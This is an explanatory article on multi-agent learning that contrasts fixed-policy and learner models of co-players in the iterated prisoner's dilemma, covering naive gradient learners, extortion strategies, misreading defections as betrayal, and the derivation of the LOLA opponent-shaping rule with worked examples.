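# Modeling other agents as learners instead of fixed policies

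## What does it mean to model another player as a learner?

Agents that meet repeatedly have reason to predict each other. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a firm, though in most of this research it is a computer program. To predict another agent, called its co-player, an agent needs a model of the co-player's policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A fixed-policy model treats this rule as constant for the whole interaction, while a learner model represents how the rule changes with the co-player's experience, including its experience of the agent's own actions. Game theorists have studied players who learn since the early 1950s. The subject is now equally part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs improve by trial and error in a shared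 environment. Both fields tend to call the co-player an "opponent", even where the two could cooperate.

The two kinds of model explain changes in behaviour differently. Suppose a co-player that has cooperated for a hundred rounds begins to defect. An agent with a fixed-policy model can conclude that it misjudged the co-player, or that the co-player has turned on it. An agent with a learner model can also consider that the co-player is adjusting its policy step by step, perhaps in response to something the agent did.

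### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments on the question use one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs, with the agent's first in each pair:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
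| **Agent defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In any one round, defecting gains the agent one point whatever the co-player does. But if both players defect, each gets −2 instead of the −1 they would get if both cooperated. In the iterated game, the same pair plays many rounds, so each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Later rounds usually count for slightly less because each payoff is multiplied by a discount factor, 0.96 in these experiments, once for every round of delay. Other studies keep the order of the payoffs but change the numbers. A score of 1 can mean mutual cooperation in one paper and mutual defection in another, so results with other payoffs need those payoffs stated beside them.

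The simplest policies that can reward and punish look back one round. Such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that when the same game repeats indefinitely, a longer memory gives a player no advantage over a co-player who remembers only the last round.

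Tit-for-tat is the best-known policy of this type. It cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move, so its five probabilities are all 0 or 1. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against a given co-player policy. Against a co-player who always defects, the best response is to defect too, which earns −2 a round instead of the −3 from cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate, which earns −1 a round. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −1.92. An agent's best response can therefore change when the co-player's policy changes.

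### Naive learners and moving targets

A policy turns situations into actions, while a learning rule turns experience into policies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) defines a learning rule as a function from the history of observations to a policy. The two are easy to confuse because a policy can react to events without learning anything. Tit-for-tat may switch between cooperation and defection every round, but its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round never change, so the survey classes it as stationary.

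The learning rule that matters most here belongs to the naive learner, an agent that improves its own return in small steps and treats the co-player as part of a static environment. Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that fix the agent's policy, θ₂ for the co-player's, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the agent's expected discounted return when the two policies meet. One step of naive learning is

θ₁ (new) = θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁

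where δ is the step size. The derivative, or gradient, measures how the agent's return would change if its own policy moved a little while θ₂ stayed where it was. The naivety lies in that last condition.

A simple case shows the consequence. Suppose both players ignore the past, and the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q. Averaging over the four cells of the table gives the agent an expected payoff of 2q − p − 2 per round. The slope in p is −1 everywhere, so a naive learner always lowers p. If both players start at 0.5, each earns −1.5. Each then lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.1, which would raise its payoff to −1.4 if the other didn't change. But because both have moved to 0.4, each gets −1.6 and sees the other cooperate less.

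When two agents learn at the same time, each faces an environment that changes because the other is learning too. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues stress that the guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold, because those methods assume fixed dynamics. An agent also causes some of the change itself. As Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, the co-player bases its next update on a history that includes the agent's actions.

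Giving naive learners richer policies does not lead them to cooperate. When Foerster and colleagues gave pairs of naive learners the full five probabilities and exact gradients, the pairs averaged −1.98 a round at the end of training across 50 runs, close to the −2 they would get if both always defected.

### Predicting a learner and influencing one

An agent that stops treating its co-player as fixed can go in two directions. It can forecast the co-player's next policy and prepare for it, or it can try to affect what that policy will be. A game that Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, use for another purpose separates the options neatly. The row player's payoff comes first:

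| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player a higher payoff than Up in either column, so a row player who models the column player as a fixed policy will choose Down. The classic method of this kind is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. It counts the co-player's past actions, treats their frequencies as a fixed policy and plays the best response, which here is Down whatever the counts. An attentive column player then settles on Left, and the row player gets 2 and the column player 1.

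Forecasting a co-player's policy can help players converge, but it doesn't by itself lead them away from a dominant action. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) had each player estimate the co-player's policy after a short learning step, then improve its own policy against that forecast instead of the current policy. They proved that in two-player, two-action games this brings the players to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, even in games where ordinary gradient steps may never converge. But Down still beats Up against every forecast of the column player. The method also leads to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because it uses policies without memory and the slope in p is −1 for every forecast of q.

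If the row player keeps playing Up, it loses a point in every round in which the column player still chooses Left. Once the column player learns that Right is the better reply to Up, the row player earns 3 and the column player earns 2, so both are better off than before. Shoham and colleagues conclude that in a multi-agent setting, "one cannot separate learning from teaching". To find this option, the row player must model how its current actions affect the column player's next policy. An agent that takes its co-player's learning into account is called learning-aware, and acting to steer that learning is called opponent shaping.

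An agent can steer a learner in the prisoner's dilemma only if its policy reacts to the learner's moves. Suppose a memoryless naive learner meets tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's last move, so its cooperation rate q equals the learner's rate p, and the learner's payoff (ignoring discounting) becomes p − 2. The slope of the payoff in p changes from −1 to +1, so the same gradient-follower now learns to cooperate. LOLA, the method Foerster and colleagues introduced, builds the co-player's next update into the agent's own gradient step, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round. Most of the agents learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to, which surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

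Steering can also be one-sided. Extortion, in Press and Dyson's sense, is a policy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while the extortioner keeps the larger share of the gains. It holds the two players' average scores to a fixed relation:

(extortioner's score − P) = χ · (co-player's score − P)

Here P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. When χ is 1, the division is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the policies that enforce it. When χ is 3 and the payoffs are those of the first table, one extortioner given by their formula cooperates with probability 6/7 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 5/14 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Against this extortioner, a co-player gets −2 by always defecting and −1.57 by always cooperating. In the second case the extortioner gets −0.71, so its gain over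 −2 is three times the co-player's.

Naive learners are especially easy to extort. Press and Dyson simulated a player that follows the gradient of its own score against a fixed extortioner. In every run they tried, the player ended up cooperating fully, even though the extortioner gained more from this than the player did, but they did not prove that this always happens. People can give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. The games were long, and the subjects knew they were playing against a machine.

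### Learning between episodes and within them

Experiments divide play into episodes, which are runs of rounds with a beginning and an end. In many of them, a learner's policy stays fixed during an episode and changes only afterwards, when training adjusts the program's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Foerster and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator collects data on the road, retrains, and sends out a new policy. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), naive learners update after every episode of 20 rounds, whereas the agent trying to shape them updates only after five episodes. An agent that sees a single episode cannot observe this learning, because the learner's policy doesn't change until the episode ends.

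Agents can also adapt within an episode. A sequence model, a network that takes in the whole history of play before each move, can behave differently in round 80 than in round 5 even though its weights haven't changed. This is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapt this way during play and through weight updates between episodes. Strictly speaking, a rule that maps entire histories to actions is one fixed policy with a long memory, so whether an agent is reacting or learning depends on how much of the past counts as part of the situation. But to a co-player who tracks only the last round, the agent's action probabilities drift, and a model with constant probabilities will predict its actions poorly.

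### Two ways to misread a defection

A co-player may defect in reply to the agent's last move, as a step in its learning, through exploration or error, or as a deliberate turn against the agent. Exploration alone can easily produce a defection, since a co-player that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round will defect at least once in ten rounds about 40 per cent of the time. Mistaking adaptation, exploration or error for a deliberate turn is a false betrayal reading, and mistaking a deliberate turn for harmless adaptation is a missed betrayal.

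Punishing an accident and excusing a deliberate betrayal both lower an agent's score. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they keep copying each other's last move and so take turns defecting, which lowers their average score from −1 to −1.5 a round. An agent that keeps cooperating with a co-player who has settled on defection gets −3 a round, when it could get −2 by defecting. Extortion makes betrayal especially easy to miss, because the extortioner in the example cooperates with a constant cooperator in five rounds out of seven. A charitable agent could mistake the defections in the other two rounds for noise indefinitely.

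"Deliberate" is an awkward word for what a program does, and a naive learner has no model of the agent it harms. It defects more because doing so raises its own return. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open-source language models by standard reinforcement learning in three two-player dilemmas. Average rewards in each game fell to the level of greedy play, although nobody had told the models to be greedy. The trained agents also exploited GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily when run at low reasoning effort. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that two naive learners built on a small language model ended in mutual defection, which has a payoff of 1 in their version of the game.

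So even when learning explains a co-player's defection, whether to respond depends on where its policy is heading and whether a response would change that. A naive learner that has drifted into defection can learn to cooperate again if defection stops being rewarded, but a fixed extortioner can't change its policy. In the example above, a victim who refuses to cooperate lowers its own payoff from −1.57 to −2 and the extortioner's from −0.71 to −2. This sacrifice benefits the victim only if the extortioner is a learner that responds by lowering its demand.

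## How does a fixed-policy model mistake adaptation for betrayal?

An agent that considers only fixed policies when explaining another agent's behavior can mistake a learner for an enemy, even if it follows the rules of probability exactly. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose the agent believes its co-player is one of two types. A reciprocator defects in 5 per cent of rounds as long as the agent cooperates, and a defector defects in 90 per cent. The agent starts with odds of 9:1 in favour of the reciprocator. After each move, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying these odds by the probability that a reciprocator would make that move, divided by the probability that a defector would. For a defection, this factor is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. One defection therefore changes the odds from 9:1 to 1:2, and the probability that the co-player is a reciprocator falls to one third.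 A second defection changes the odds to 1:36, and the probability falls below 3 per cent.

Suppose the agent also considers a third type, a learner whose cooperation has dipped but will recover if it is rewarded. This learner defects half the time in the first two rounds of the dip, and 30 per cent of the time in the third if the agent has kept rewarding cooperation. The agent gives the learner a starting probability of 30 per cent, taken from the reciprocator's share, and leaves the defector at 10 per cent.

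| Co-player's moves so far | Belief in defector, two types | Belief in defector, three types | Belief in learner, three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Defect | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Defect, defect | 97% | 51% | 48% |
| Defect, defect, cooperate | 79% | 13% | 85% |
| Defect, defect, defect | 99.8% | 76% | 24% |

After two defections, the agent that knows only two types is almost certain that it faces a defector, while the agent that knows three types is undecided. A single cooperative move then nearly convinces the second agent that it faces a recovering learner, because such a learner is seven times as likely as a defector to make that move. The first agent still thinks it is probably facing a defector.

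These beliefs lead to different actions. With the payoffs from the earlier examples, the agent loses one point by cooperating for one more round. If that restores mutual cooperation, the agent earns one point more in each later round than under mutual defection. After two defections, the agent with three types assigns a 49 per cent probability to its co-player not being a defector, so cooperating once more is worthwhile if the restored cooperation would last at least three rounds. The agent with two types assigns this a probability of 2.7 per cent, so cooperation would have to last more than 37 rounds.

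Adding a learner to the agent's hypotheses does not guarantee a better judgment. If the learner hypothesis starts with a probability of 5 per cent instead of 30, the agent is 85 per cent confident after two defections that it faces a defector. The example also works only because the learner hypothesis predicts that defections will soon become rarer, a prediction that further play could disprove. If the hypothesis instead allowed a learner to do anything for any length of time, it would fit every run of defections, and an agent that held it could miss a real betrayal indefinitely.

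The two-type agent goes wrong because it assumes that defections are independent and occur at a constant rate. If a reciprocator defects in 5 per cent of rounds, the chance of two defections in a row is then 1 in 400. But a learner's defections come in clusters, because each one reflects a change in policy that may last for a while.

### How common the assumption is

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, identifies a common assumption that the other agent's behaviour will not change, which learning agents and humans easily violate. Some of the methods it covers allow limited change, for instance by letting the other agent occasionally switch between several fixed behaviours or by giving recent observations more weight. The survey calls modelling changing behaviour "notoriously difficult" because there is almost no limit to what another agent might do next.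 *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this moving-target problem "policy drift".

New methods still assume that a co-player's policy is fixed, often for good reasons. In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) estimate a co-player's strategy in poker and negotiation games where part of each encounter stays hidden, which is hard even when the strategy is fixed. They note that a Bayesian agent with a library of candidate strategies can become convinced of a single candidate even when the co-player is mixing several. One of their methods therefore estimates the mixture, and it finds near-optimal replies to co-players that the library can represent. But it only counts how often each kind of encounter occurred and ignores their order. It would produce the same model for a co-player that cooperated ninety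 times and then defected ten times as for one that defected ten times and then cooperated ninety times.

### How retaliation makes the misreading true

If the agent did not act on its false belief, later evidence would correct it. In the two-type example, each cooperative move multiplies the odds in favour of the reciprocator by 9.5, so two cooperative moves after the two defections would raise the probability of a reciprocator back to 71 per cent. But an agent convinced that it faces a defector will defect too, and the other agent, being a learner, will learn from those defections.

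Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a formula for what it learns. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The agent cooperates with probability q after the learner defects, and with probability q + r after the learner cooperates. The number r, the agent's degree of reciprocity, measures how much its behaviour depends on the learner's last move. If the learner cooperates in a share x of rounds over the long run, the agent cooperates in a share q + rx, and up to a constant the learner's payoff per round is

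b(q + rx) − cx

The slope in x is br − c, so a learner that follows its gradient cooperates more when r is greater than c/b and less when r is smaller. In the payoff table of the earlier examples, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two, so the threshold is 1/2. Tit-for-tat (r = 1) is above this threshold, and an agent that always defects (r = 0) is below it.

An agent that mistakes a learner's temporary drop in cooperation for a permanent turn to defection will defect, since that is the best response to a defector, and so teach the learner to defect. Suppose the learner's rate of cooperation has fallen to 0.7 and changes by 0.1 with each update. Against tit-for-tat, it returns to 1 after three updates, but against an agent that now always defects, it reaches 0 after seven. By then the learner defects in every round, so the agent's model predicts its moves almost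 perfectly, and the recent record contains no evidence of the original mistake.

Answering a defection with a defection doesn't harm the learner's incentives as long as the agent also answers cooperation with cooperation. The agent harms those incentives when it stops responding to what the learner does.

A snapshot of the co-players' policies may not show whether a dip in cooperation will end in recovery. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 gradient learners who all played each other, at the same cost-to-benefit ratio. In every population, the learners' willingness to cooperate after a defection first fell to its minimum. When all of them learned at the same speed, they went on to defect unconditionally. When their speeds varied, some slow learners were still rewarding cooperation at that point, and the population recovered. It moved towards generous tit-for-tat, which returns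 cooperation and, at these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. Someone who measured forgiveness at the low point and assumed it was fixed would have given up on both populations. However, this kind of recovery seems to need many learners. Random noise in the learning process also allowed a population with uniform speeds to recover, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection.

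### Inferring what the co-player meant to do

An agent can also start the spiral by misreading an accident, and there is experimental evidence for this. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which noise flips each player's intended move with a fixed probability. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

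The study compared two agents. The action-based agent treats the players' actual moves as the state of the game, so it cannot represent a defection as an accident. The intention-based agent treats both players' intentions as hidden states and their moves as noisy evidence of those states. Both agents estimate the co-player's policy during play by counting how often one state follows another. They choose their moves by active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent values an action for its expected payoff and the information it will bring.

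When the intention-based agent sees a defection after mutual cooperation, the probability that the co-player meant to cooperate is

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p))

where ε is the noise level and p is the learned probability that the co-player intends to cooperate in that situation. The result is above one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. When two such agents played each other at 10 per cent noise, p was 0.907 after 500 rounds, which gives a 52 per cent chance of an accident. At 15 per cent noise p was 0.761 and the chance only 36 per cent. More noise makes accidents more frequent, yet a single defection looked less like an accident, because the agents had come to expect less goodwill.

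Mahadew and Shock ran their main experiments 30 times at each noise level from 0 to 25 per cent, with 5,000 rounds per run. Against tit-for-tat, the intention-based agent did better than the action-based one until the two converged at 25 per cent noise. The lead may be small, because in the shorter runs used to choose settings, the two selected agents both scored 2.57 a round against tit-for-tat at 10 per cent noise. In those runs, the intention-based agent still reached mutual cooperation more often, in 63 per cent of rounds compared with 57 per cent. Inferring intentions was also not enough by itself. When they removed the value the agents placed on information, neither agent exceeded 20 per cent mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat when there was noise.

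A charitable reading lowered the intention-based agent's score against win-stay lose-shift, a policy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Constant defection exploits this policy. It cooperates and gets 0, then switches to defection and gets 1, which also counts as bad, so it switches back. The exploiter alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as the payoff for mutual cooperation. Both agents learned to defect constantly at every noise level above zero, but the intention-based agent took longer to start and so scored slightly less.

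When two intention-based agents played each other, they cooperated almost perfectly without noise, and at 5 per cent noise they did better than a pair of action-based agents. Between 10 and 15 per cent noise, their mutual cooperation collapsed to a quarter of all rounds and their scores dropped below those of the action-based pair, whose cooperation declined gradually over the whole range of noise levels.

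Mahadew and Shock trace the collapse to a chain of beliefs. Noise changes the players' moves but not their intentions. Eventually, a flipped move pushes one agent's belief in the other's good intentions below one half, and that agent then intends to defect. Its co-player correctly infers hostile intent and retaliates. Both agents count the new defections, so each expects less cooperation from then on. Tit-for-tat stops this process because it has no beliefs for noise to distort and returns to cooperation as soon as the agent does.

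The agents could still recognise accidents as well as before. By Mahadew and Shock's calculation, at 15 per cent noise an agent that forgives up to two defections in five rounds would forgive a well-meaning co-player 97 per cent of the time and a hostile one 3 per cent of the time. But as noise rose, the estimated chance that the co-player would keep good intentions for five rounds, which is how far ahead these agents planned, fell from 79 per cent at 5 per cent noise to 61 at 10 and about 26 at 15. Mahadew and Shock conclude that the spiral results from accurate inference. This is true of the later rounds, in which both agents really were hostile, but the first retaliation still rested on a false reading of betrayal, and it led to the hostility that the agents later detected accurately.

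Initial beliefs mattered most near the noise level at which cooperation broke down. At 15 per cent noise, pairs that began by assuming the other player would reciprocate sustained mutual cooperation in 71 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent for pairs with no initial leaning and 14 per cent for pairs that expected defection.

Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about learners. First, Mahadew and Shock gave the true noise level only to the intention-based agent. They argue that an agent that cannot represent intentions could not use this information, but also report that an action-based agent with suitable initial beliefs about noise recovers much of the advantage. Second, they varied execution noise, not learning. A flipped move carries no information about the next one, whereas a step of learning changes a policy for many rounds, so an agent that is good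 at forgiving isolated accidents may still misjudge a learner.

The co-player adapts only in the games between two inferring agents, and there the agents' method breaks down. As Mahadew and Shock point out, counting past responses to estimate a policy assumes the policy is stationary. When both players revise their policies in reply to each other, the counts mix evidence about policies that no longer exist. Mahadew and Shock suggest that an agent could forget old evidence or look for points where the co-player's behaviour changed.

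### Waiting before revising the model

A simpler remedy is to revise the model less often. In their preliminary runs, Mahadew and Shock varied how many rounds pass before the agent updates its estimate of the co-player's policy. For pairs of intention-based agents that plan five rounds ahead, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation was as follows:

| Rounds between updates | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise |
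|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

With frequent updates, an agent revises its estimate of the co-player after every unlucky streak, and the co-player then reacts to the resulting change in behaviour. Slow updates perform slightly worse when there is no noise. They also brought no benefit against tit-for-tat, where updating every five or ten rounds worked best. Slow updates therefore helped most when the co-player was also forming estimates of the agent.

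*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes an agent whose delay in revising its model of the co-player depends on the evidence. The agent keeps a separate rule for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, such as "after we both cooperate, the co-player cooperates", and begins by assuming that the co-player plays tit-for-tat. Once the co-player has behaved the same way several times in a situation, the agent adopts that behaviour as a firm rule. If a move then breaks the rule, the agent marks the rule as violated and starts a count, but keeps playing as if the rule still held. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. The agent concludes that the co-player has changed only when the count exceeds a threshold. It then begins to learn new rules while keeping the old ones provisionally.

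The best threshold among the versions they tried was four. Their calculation suggests why a lower one would be risky. In a game of 200 rounds with 10 per cent noise, there is an 84 per cent chance that accidents hit two consecutive rounds at some point, a 16 per cent chance that they hit three in a row, and about a 2 per cent chance that they hit four. An agent that drew conclusions from two surprising moves, like the one in the two-type example, would misjudge a well-meaning co-player in most games of this length.

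Au and Nau justify the delay on the grounds that tolerating a real defector for a few rounds loses a few points, while in their experience cooperation is hard to restore once both players have settled on defection. In a 2005 competition with 10 per cent noise and 165 entrants, their best program came third and tit-for-tat came 33rd. The top two programs each relied on a team of helper programs that sacrificed their own scores. Against programs that did not use such teams, Au and Nau's program reached mutual cooperation in 54 per cent of rounds, compared with 33 per cent for tit-for-tat. Despite its patience, it cooperated with a defecting co-player less often than tit-for-tat did, in 15 per cent of rounds compared with 20 per cent.

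The method has performed well against later competitors. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that it had the highest scores in tournaments with 5 per cent noise, ahead of strategies trained under the same noise. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran tournaments between strategies drawn at random from a collection of 195. Au and Nau's agent had a median normalised rank of 0 in tournaments with noise of up to 10 per cent, so it won at least half of those it entered.

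These tournaments do not show how the method would fare against gradient learners. One weakness that matters against them is that the agent separates accidents from changes but does not infer what caused a change or whether it will continue. Once it has accepted a new set of rules, it plans its moves as if the co-player will keep following them. It can also miss a gradual change, because every cooperative move resets its count of defections. If a co-player came to defect after 40 per cent of the rounds in which both had cooperated, it would take about 160 such rounds on average to produce five defections in a row in that situation. Au and Nau recognise the danger of deliberate abuse and describe a "hypocrite" that plays like tit-for-tat but slips in an occasional unprovoked defection, which their agent cannot tell from noise.

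### Detecting harm without asking about its cause

Some agents respond to defection without modeling why it happened. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained a defection detector for games in which one player can fine another by giving up some of its own reward. The detector is a neural network that learns which of the co-player's possible actions would hurt the agent's reward the most. It assigns each action a probability, and the agent counts an action as a defection if that probability is greater than one divided by the number of possible actions. In a game where players contribute to a common pool, the agent imposed the largest fines on players who gave nothing, smaller fines on those who contributed partially, and none on those who contributed fully.

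This definition covers deliberate betrayals, random slips and steps in a learning process alike. To tell these causes apart, a detector would need something to compare the action with, such as the moves that a learning rule agreed on in advance would have produced. Still, the detector worked well in the four games where Tang and colleagues tested its contribution. In one of them, two agents collect coins, and each can take coins that belong to the other. When this happens, the owner loses more than the taker gains. Pairs with the trained detector earned about 24.6 points together, while pairs with a random network in its place earned almost nothing.

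One likely reason is that the agent punishes harmful actions without permanently judging the co-player. The fine follows the harmful action and stops when the action stops, so a learner always has something to gain by changing its behaviour. When a misled agent switches to constant defection, the learner loses that incentive.

The agent also tracks whether its punishments have any effect by comparing how often the co-player defects in different windows of time. If defections do not become rarer, it punishes less often in later windows. Tang and colleagues tested this against co-players with fixed rules and co-players that were learning. The agent at first punished a constant defector frequently, then cut back when the fines changed nothing. It also punished learners less over time, because they had begun to cooperate.

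The agent thus crudely distinguishes co-players that respond to its actions from those that do not, without modelling how either kind makes its choices. The distinction does not depend on intent. A well-meaning co-player with a constant rate of accidents would not improve under punishment, so the agent would treat it like a stubborn defector.

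## How does an agent anticipate and influence another's next learning step?

An agent that punishes less when punishment has no effect finds out by trial whether its co-player responds. If it knew how the co-player learns, it could calculate the response in advance. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) takes this approach and is the starting point for research on opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues released the method in September 2017 and presented it at a conference in 2018. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, calculates the co-player's next learning step, and adjusts its own policy so that this step leads to a better outcome for the LOLA agent.

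### The derivation

As before, θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the agent's and the co-player's policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected returns. To keep the formulas short, suppose a single number determines each policy. With more numbers, the products become matrix products but mean the same thing.

The agent begins with the step it expects from the co-player:

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

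This is the naive learning step from before, taken from the co-player's side. The factor η sets the length of the step. *COLA* (2022) calls it the look-ahead rate because it is the learning rate the agent assumes, which may differ from the co-player's actual rate. The right-hand side contains θ₁ because the co-player learns by playing against the agent. By changing θ₁, the agent changes what the co-player learns.

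A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the co-player's current policy. A LOLA agent tries to increase its return after the co-player has taken the expected step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

If the step is short, a straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) comes close to this value:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The added term is the length of the co-player's step multiplied by what the agent gains for each unit the co-player moves. To find out how to change its own policy, the agent differentiates the whole expression with respect to θ₁. Both factors of the added term depend on θ₁, so there are three terms in the result:

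∂V₁/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁) · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The first is the naive gradient. The second corrects it for the fact that the co-player will soon have a different policy. The third measures how the agent's policy alters the co-player's step, and what that alteration is worth to the agent. Foerster and colleagues dropped the second term because they wanted to concentrate on influence. The definition of Δθ₂ turns ∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁ into η · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂, and the LOLA rule follows:

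θ₁ (new) = θ₁ + δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂]

Without the last product, this would be naive learning. The product is a second-order term because it contains the derivative of a derivative. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains its two factors with players called Alice and Bob. One factor describes how Alice's return depends on Bob's policy, and the other describes how Bob's learning step depends on Alice's policy. If the first is zero, Alice gains nothing by influencing Bob, and if the second is zero, she can't influence him. In either case, she learns exactly as a naive learner would.

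### A game of mutual help

A game with two variables shows the rule at work. Let a be the agent's level of help and b the co-player's, both between 0 and 1, with returns

V₁ = 3b − a and V₂ = 2ab − b

Each player loses 1 for each unit of help it gives. The agent gets 3 for each unit of the co-player's help. The co-player gets 2a for each unit of help it gives, so it benefits from helping only if the agent helps too. The slope of V₂ in b is 2a − 1, so a naive co-player learns to help more when a is above one half and less when a is below it.

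The naive gradient for a is −1, so a naive agent always cuts its help. For the LOLA term, ∂V₁/∂b is 3 and ∂²V₂/∂a∂b is 2, which gives a slope of

−1 + 3 · 2 · η = −1 + 6η

An agent that assumes a look-ahead rate above 1/6 therefore increases its help, while a naive agent reduces it. In this game the straight-line approximation is exact and the dropped middle term is zero, so the whole difference between the two agents comes from influence.

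Suppose a starts at 0.4 and b at 0.5. The co-player's learning rate is 0.5, which the LOLA agent correctly assumes, and both kinds of agent use a step size δ of 0.1.

| Updates | Naive agent: a | Co-player: b | Agent's return | LOLA agent: a | Co-player: b | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
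| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

After one update, the LOLA agent is worse off than the naive one because it has raised its help while the co-player has cut its own. An agent with a fixed-policy model might well conclude that the co-player cut its help in response to the increase, but the co-player was still responding to the old value of a, which was below one half. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that LOLA gets this timing slightly wrong. Its formula treats the co-player's next step as a response to the policy the agent is now choosing, although the co-player cannot see that policy until the step after. In this game, the error only delays the reward.

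### Forecasting without influence

The policy-prediction method that Zhang and Lesser published in 2010 uses the same forecast in a different way. In the notation above, their agent follows the slope of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) but treats Δθ₂ as a fixed number when it differentiates. It prepares for the co-player's next policy as one might prepare for a change in the weather. Letcher and colleagues call this method LookAhead, and their three-term formula shows how it relates to LOLA:

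| Rule | Naive gradient | Correction for the co-player's next policy | Influence on the co-player's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | yes | no | no |
| LookAhead | yes | yes | no |
| LOLA (2018) | yes | no | yes |
| Full derivative | yes | yes | yes |

In the helping game a forecast makes no difference, because the slope of V₁ in a is −1 whatever the co-player does. LookAhead is useful where naive learners would circle an equilibrium instead of reaching it. In a zero-sum example from Letcher and colleagues, one player controls x and loses xy, while the other controls y and gains xy. The only equilibrium is at x = y = 0, and naive learners spiral away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, their squared distance from it grows by 1 per cent at each step, but it shrinks by about 1 per cent if both players look ahead by a step of the same size.

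Zhang and Lesser showed that one forecasting player is enough to bring a two-action game to equilibrium, even if the other follows its plain gradient. But the forecast must be short. An agent that looks too far ahead may prepare for a policy the co-player never adopts, and in some games the pair then settles at a point that is not an equilibrium. The theory assumes that the agent knows the co-player's current policy and either its gradient or its payoffs, though Zhang and Lesser developed a practical version that needs only the agent's own rewards.

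Constant mutual defection is an equilibrium of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so agents can reach an equilibrium without cooperating. LookAhead agents mostly defected when Letcher and colleagues tested them in this game.

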